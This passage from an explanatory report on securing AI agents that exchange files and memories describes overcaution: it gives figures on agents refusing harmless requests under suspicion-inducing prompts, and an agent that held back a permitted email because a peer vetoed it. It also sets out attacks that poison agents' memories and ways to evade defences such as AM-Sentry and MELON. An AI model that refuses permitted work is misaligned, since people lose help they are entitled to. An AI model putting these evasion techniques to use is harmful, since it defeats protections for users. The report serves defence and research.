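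Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, had better results with a more detailed check called AM-Sentry. They first attacked five memory systems with emails and calendar invitations, one of which falsely said that a colleague's address had changed. Without a defence, the systems stored about 98% of the false memories, and the agents acted on them in about 60% of later tests. A detector trained to recognise prompt injections caught none of the messages.

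AM-Sentry offers three levels of strictness. At the lowest, a model simply decides whether an entry looks useful. At the middle level, the model scores the entry's usefulness u, trustworthiness r, type t and origin o, and ordinary code calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

The entry gets in if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user's own statements and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

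Suppose A's file gets the same origin score as an untrusted email. The instruction to copy status reports to an outside address has V = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it. If A had described the copying as a workflow, V would be 0.56, just low enough to pass. The remark about the backup is a fact, so its V is 0 wherever it came from. If the model rates it as essential (u = 1), U is at least 0.6, and AM-Sentry admits the remark even if the model rates it as completely untrustworthy.

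The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist, which includes whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A second model then looks for signs that the entry has misled the first. This level let in about 15% of the false memories with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues also added a second check when the agent retrieves memories. With both protections, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the first three models and 20% of the time on Llama.

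AM-Sentry had little effect on ordinary work in a simulated office week. On the memory system the researchers describe most fully, scores for matching reference answers usually fell by no more than 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. But the attacker in these tests did not know about AM-Sentry, and the researchers chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

Wang and colleagues point out that any check made when an entry is saved covers only one entry at a time. An attacker may therefore be able to split a claim into fragments that each look harmless. They also tested a defence that ranks retrieved memories by source, with a weight of 0.3 for messages from other agents and 0.9 for summaries. If agent B summarised agent A's message and the system recorded the entry only as a summary, the weight of A's claim would triple.

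### Removing what gets through

Some false memories will get past these checks, and an owner then has to find and delete them. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 hostile entries and seven clean-up methods, which it scored by

recovery = H(share of hostile entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the entries' return

where H is the harmonic mean. Doing nothing scores 0, and so does wiping the whole memory. The best method, at 0.64, was to delete everything that came from untrusted sources. A set of detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the hostile entries read like plausible facts.

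Deletion by source works only if B recorded the source, and it must also reach any summaries and copies made from the entry. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that found leftover content after incomplete deletion and called verified forgetting an open problem. An expiry date removes false entries that nobody has identified, but it also removes true ones, and it comes too late if the agent has already acted on a false entry.

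### Before the agent acts

A harness can restrict what an agent can do after it reads something untrusted. In Zha and Wang's system, the agent can still summarise, classify and analyse the text. Until the harness clears the context or something outside the model checks the material, high-risk actions, such as messaging other agents or writing to trusted memory, are blocked or require approval. This would cover a file that B is reading for the first time, which a rule about stored files could not.

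Human approval is the usual fallback for actions that software can't reliably allow or block. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue and that attackers can also deceive the person approving them. OpenAI tries to make its requests rarer and more specific. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a safeguard called Safe Url either blocks it or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. B's owner would probably notice a status report addressed to a stranger, but a request to delete tables "already covered by backup" would look routine.

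### Attacks on a known defence

Many published tests of defences use attacks that weren't designed to beat the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get forbidden output. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, tried it on the protected model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found attack success rates near zero.

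Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of standard attacks, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapted attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 2% to 96%. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Attackers who knew this wrote text that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time. In a contest held for the same study, more than 500 people together beat every defence they faced.

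These attackers had plenty of computing power and often received detailed feedback, which someone sending B a single file might not have. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Training can make models much harder to fool if the attacks used in training keep improving. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained against a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker, GPT-Red, for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while completing their tasks. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also got a real vending machine agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, with no loss of general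 ability.

That is a large improvement, but the test used GPT-Red, the same attacker that helped train the model. A different attacker may find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. In the MemoryDojo tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, another model from the same generation, still stored most of the planted text and often acted on it later.

A sandbox, CaMeL's fixed plan, FIDES's policy checks and Zha and Wang's promotion test don't require a model to recognise an attack. Their guarantees hold even if the file completely fools the model that reads it, provided that the software has no flaws and the labels and policies are right. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke separated planning from reading or enforced trust labels in software. AM-Sentry, the health-record guard, prompt-injection detectors, OpenAI's training and a warning in SOUL.md all depend on a model's judgement. They can make attacks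 much rarer, but they may work less well against an attacker who has studied them.

### What these designs do about false beliefs

A design that blocks forbidden actions does little to prevent a permitted action based on a false belief, such as B's deletion of the archive tables. Even a system with perfect labels can't ensure that the model draws the right conclusion from trusted data. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the agent was supposed to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. It never read the transactions' descriptions, which were untrusted. It changed the password because one amount was large, and this broke no rule.

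A memory system can make false beliefs less likely by storing what others say as claims instead of facts. B would then remember only that A said the backup covers the archive tables. In 42 trials in *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system that stored statements this way never asserted a planted claim as fact. The trials used only 14 different questions and did not test what an agent with tools would do.

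The harness can also require a check before a risky step. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with software that examines the whole plan before the agent runs any of it. Under one of their rules for a security team, if the quarantined model supplied a computer's name, the agent may not disconnect that computer from the network until a separate step has confirmed the name. If a plan breaks a rule, the software explains the violation to the planning model so that it can write a better plan. B's owner could similarly forbid deletions based on an outside file until B has read its own server's backup settings. The rule would guarantee that B reads the settings, but B could still misunderstand them.

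Finally, the owner can make mistakes reversible. If B's deletion tool moved tables to a holding area for a month, B could act on A's remark and still recover the data. This would delay freeing the disk space, but it would protect the tables whether A had lied, made a mistake or passed on someone else's error.

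## When should an agent refuse what another agent offers?

An agent should refuse another agent's file if its task doesn't need the file, if its principals haven't authorised the exchange, or if it can't open the file safely. It can also accept less than the sender offers, such as a single answer instead of a whole set of notes. It shouldn't refuse everything, because an agent that is too suspicious turns down useful help as well as attacks.

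### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) gives the example of Claude negotiating for one person with an agent that represents someone else. The other agent has no authority over Claude, even if it is also a Claude model. Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous in return, and can treat it with suspicion if it is clearly acting in bad faith. Claude should judge other material by its source, so it can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool but should be more sceptical of an unreliable website.

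OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the work within both, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Another firm's agent is not part of that order. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous version and found the order essentially unchanged. But the list of main risks now includes manipulation by third parties, and a new rule forbids the model from delegating to get around a restriction. If B's owner has told it not to open outside files, B can't have a helper agent open them instead. The model must also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

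Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the new examples. In one, the model proposes limits before booking a business trip, such as $4,000 and 24 hours, and may not exceed them even if that would benefit the user. In another, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking, but it should still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. Under that rule, agent D would probably have had to ask before paying Marlow's invoice into a new account.

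| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count | Anthropic, operators and users, with trust roughly in that order | OpenAI, developers and users, each within the limits set by those before |
| When to ask a person | When unsure what its principals want, but no more often than a simple task needs | When a request is unclear, or when the person might not endorse it on reflection |
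| How to treat a peer | With courtesy, but no duty to obey | As a possible source of manipulation, and never as a way round a restriction |

Claude's constitution has a few sentences on other agents, but they don't settle whether to open a particular file. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the constitution doesn't really consider communication between agents, which is a little harsh. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on systems that involve several models. Models also fall short of the existing rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

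### Five questions to ask before opening a file

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, but thinks rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All of these can apply to a file from an unfamiliar agent, because the file may alter the judgement B would use to assess it. B or its harness should therefore start with some fixed questions.

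1. Does the task need the file? If B can easily find the same information itself, the file is worth very little. The sender's enthusiasm is no evidence of need.
2. Has a principal authorised the exchange? The approval can be general. A user who tells B to work with A's firm on the move has approved ordinary technical notes, but not a change to B's instruction files. A peer's approval doesn't count.
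3. Would a smaller or more structured answer do? B may only need to know which tool failed on large tables. It can ask for the tool's name, the date and how A found out.
4. Can B open the file in isolation, with no passwords within reach and no way to send messages or change its own instructions? If it can't, it should refuse the file or ask its owner to arrange this.
5. Must B store anything from the file? Often it can use the information once and discard it. If it has to keep a claim, it should record the source and an expiry date with it, and keep it out of any file that the harness loads as standing guidance.

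B can answer the first three questions without seeing the file. But the offer is also text and could contain an injection, so a carefully designed harness would show the model only a few fixed fields, such as the sender's name and the file's type and size. The owner can settle the second and fourth questions in advance for whole classes of files, so B needn't ask about each one.

None of the questions is about whether the sender is honest, since even an honest sender may pass on a poisoned memory.

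With A's migration notes, B would have reached the third question and asked which tools had failed. It would not have received the installation script or the instruction about status reports. It would also have missed the remark about the nightly backup, so it would have had to check its own server's settings before deleting anything.

### What to say when refusing

B should tell the sender that it hasn't opened the file and say what it would accept instead. It doesn't need to accuse the sender, which may be sincere, or make up an excuse. But it shouldn't say which check the file failed, because a hostile sender could then rewrite the file until it passed. It also shouldn't reveal confidential details of its task. If B suspects that the sender is compromised, it's better to tell the sender's owner than the sender, provided B can reach the owner without relying on the sender.

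B's own user needs to know more, including who offered the file, what B declined, what part of the task remains undone, and whether any of the text reached the model or its memory. B should describe the file in general terms and leave the original where a person can inspect it. If B pastes the suspicious text into its report, the next agent to read the report will be exposed to the same injection.

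Anthropic allows Claude to decline a task without giving its reasons, but wants it to be open that it isn't helping. It also wants Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, and compares this to a surgeon who should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. So if B can see from the start that a task requires a file it isn't allowed to open, it should say so before starting.

A refusal may leave B unable to finish its task. In another of OpenAI's examples, which Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Similarly, B shouldn't reconsider its refusal of a dangerous file just because it is stuck, as most of the agents on OpenAI's message board were.

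### "My full memory, so that you can trust me"

Suppose B is moving the shop's records when an agent it doesn't know contacts it. The other agent says it has done similar work and offers B "my full memory, so that you can trust me".

The offer fails the first question because B needs to know how to move some tables, and almost everything in the stranger's memory will be about something else. The file's stated purpose is to change B's opinion of the sender, which isn't part of B's task.

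It wouldn't be good evidence for that purpose either. A hostile agent could invent a convincing memory as easily as an honest agent could share a real one. To judge it, B would have to read a very long text from a sender it has no reason to trust, which is what an attacker would want. OpenAI has found that the most effective real prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering. This offer uses a familiar form of it, in which a show of openness makes the other side feel obliged to reciprocate.

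The full memory the stranger is offering would normally contain its users' private information. If the stranger's owner hasn't approved the disclosure, the stranger is leaking data and would be a poor choice to trust with anyone else's. If the owner has approved it, B might wonder why. The memory may also be fabricated, in which case nobody's privacy is at stake, but B has even less reason to read it.

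B might be under some pressure to send its own memory in return. Under OpenAI's new rules on context, its models should not share remembered information unnecessarily, even in small ways. In one example, a model writing to a user's colleagues about changing a restaurant knows from an earlier conversation that the user is pregnant, but should mention only dietary restrictions.

B should therefore decline the memory and, if the stranger might know something useful, ask one question whose answer it can check. For example, B could ask which version of the database software caused the trouble, then look for the fault in the software maker's list of known problems. An honest stranger loses nothing by this, because B still uses what it knows. If the stranger won't answer until B has read the whole memory, B has some reason to distrust the offer.

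The answer could change if B's owner had a contract with the stranger's owner and wanted the two agents to share their records. Even then, B would need only the entries about the move.

### Moving a user's memories to a new assistant

Suppose a user has worked with one assistant for a year and wants to switch to another without explaining everything again. Some assistants, including OpenClaw, have an import feature for this. The imported file may be as long as the stranger's file, but the same questions have different answers.

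When a user asks a new assistant to import an old assistant's memory file, the new assistant shouldn't refuse it, because the task needs the file and a principal has authorised it. Storing the contents is the purpose of the import, though the user can choose a smaller transfer, such as their writing preferences and current projects but not old conversations. The new assistant also shouldn't assume that the user's approval makes every entry true. The user may not know that a document planted a false preference in the old assistant's memory months earlier.

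OpenClaw keeps imported memories in a separate folder of text files, so the user can find them more easily and correct or delete individual lines. A false entry can still do harm if a later search returns it.

The user is also unusually good at this kind of check. Unlike a scanner, they can tell at a glance whether they want every invoice copied to an outside accountant. The false memories that worked best in the *Hidden in Memory* tests looked like ordinary preferences or workflow steps, which are the kinds of entries a user can judge. Users are less reliable on technical claims, such as which tables a backup covers.

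Few people will read a thousand entries, so an import feature should show the most consequential ones first. These include entries with a payment account, an outside address, a standing instruction, or a statement that the user has already approved something. Entries about minor preferences, such as the user's favourite font, can come later.

Some checking can also happen later, when an entry affects a decision. In an example Infobae describes, OpenAI's model may compare job offers using the user's earlier preference for predictable hours if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. In another example, which thezvi quotes, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before placing the order, the model should point out the allergy and ask whether to add a note, rather than ignore the email or add the note without asking. An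 assistant could treat an imported memory the same way the first time it affects a decision.

### What too much suspicion costs

Anthropic tells Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. It warns against overcautious behaviour such as refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms, assuming bad intent without cause, and checking in more often than a simple task requires. An agent that refuses every file will repeat work others have done and may miss corrections to its own mistakes.

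Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured part of this drawback. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, one of which managed the project. After the agents had begun work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They tested 12 such instructions three times each for every combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions, for a total of 900 runs. The attack could succeed only if a deceived agent ordered the dangerous procedure, and the instruction often had to pass through several agents first.

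Two of the defences were instructions in the agents' system prompts. One told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to act against the spread of such messages. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of handling an unrelated attack well, either by refusing or by both refusing and warning colleagues.

A separate experiment tested how often agents with each defence would follow six unusual but harmless instructions. The table gives the averages.

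| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to beware and act | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The effect was clearest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the instruction to beware, it prevented 100% of explosions, up from 80.6% without a defence, but followed only 26.1% of the harmless instructions, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on both measures with the instruction, although the fall in safety could be due to chance because each condition had only 36 runs.

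Whether the instruction to beware is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If 2% of requests were hostile, then at the average rates the instruction would lead agents to refuse about 160 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stopped. This is only a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different experiments, but it shows how many harmless requests general suspicion can block when most peers are honest. That many refusals might be justified to prevent an explosion, but not a wrongly formatted spreadsheet.

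The false memories barely reduced cooperation, and the more active one was also the best defence on average. They probably work, as memory poisoning does, because agents tend to imitate the cases in their memory. An example may also show an agent what an attack looks like more precisely than a general warning does. But the simpler false memory didn't help GPT-4o mini, which avoided the explosion in half of its runs with or without it.

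Peigné and colleagues point out that following odd instructions is only a stand-in for good teamwork, and that they used simple attacks in a single setting. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI reports that its later training against prompt injections did not reduce GPT-5.6's general ability, so defences may not have to make agents less cooperative, though general ability isn't the same as willingness to help a peer. The study's most useful lesson is that tests of a defence need to measure cooperation too, because a developer who had measured only the explosions would have thought the instructions nearly as good as the best false memory.

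### Honest agents that can't prove it

Strict identity rules are hardest on newcomers. An honest agent from a small firm may have a new web domain, no ratings and no customers in common with B's owner. An attacker who has just changed names looks the same, so B has to treat the honest agent with the same suspicion.

When Claude can't verify a user's intentions, Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to do serious harm. It can carry out others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage. This approach also suits offers from other agents, and the earlier rule for accepting unchecked files works the same way.

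B can therefore work with unknown agents by limiting what it risks instead of trying to assess their characters. It can accept a suggestion it can test, such as a faster query that it runs on a copy of the data. If the query returns the same rows in half the time, it doesn't matter who wrote it, as long as B runs it where it can do no damage. B can also safely ask for a short factual answer that it can check by looking it up.

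An agent that has given several good answers deserves a little more trust, but not unlimited trust, because an attacker could give 20 honest answers to prepare for one dishonest one. The owner of the receiving agent should therefore limit what that agent can lose in any single exchange, however good the other agent's record is.

### Warnings from strangers

Suppose an unknown agent warns agent B that a package B is about to install contains malware. If B ignores all warnings from strangers, it may install the malware, but if it obeys them all, anyone can stop its work by sending one.

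Under Anthropic's rules, Claude can be less wary of unverified requests to be more careful than of unverified requests to unlock something, since it would usually agree to be careful anyway. But Anthropic cautions that somebody may deceive Claude to provoke a harmful intervention, and that this can be hard to detect within one conversation.

B can often check the warning without accepting the remedy. Waiting ten minutes to look up the package in a security database does little harm and doesn't require B to trust the stranger. But a "clean" version that the stranger recommends is an offered file, and B should ask the same questions about it as about any other. B should also ask them before deleting something, changing a setting or moving money to a safe account at the stranger's request.

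One of the attacks in the laboratory took this form. An agent called Edison received and passed on a false report that terrorists had taken over the facility, along with an urgent "safety" procedure that would have caused the explosion. The agents in that run had the false memory of refusing an attack and warning others. The manager didn't order the procedure or pass it on. It told another agent only that somebody had reported an emergency, and asked it to stay alert and report anything unusual.

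B should check a warning if the chance that it is true, multiplied by the loss that checking would prevent, is greater than the loss from checking. If B loses 1 point by checking and would lose 100 to the malware, it should check as long as more than 1% of such warnings are true. An attacker could send thousands of false warnings to waste B's time, but the share that turned out to be true would soon fall below 1%. B could then stop checking warnings from new senders individually and run its own routine scan instead.

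A call for caution can also block the better course of action. For example, one of OpenAI's agents didn't email a dataset's owner to ask for access because another agent vetoed the email. The other agent had no authority to forbid it, so the first should have treated the objection as a reason to ask a person.
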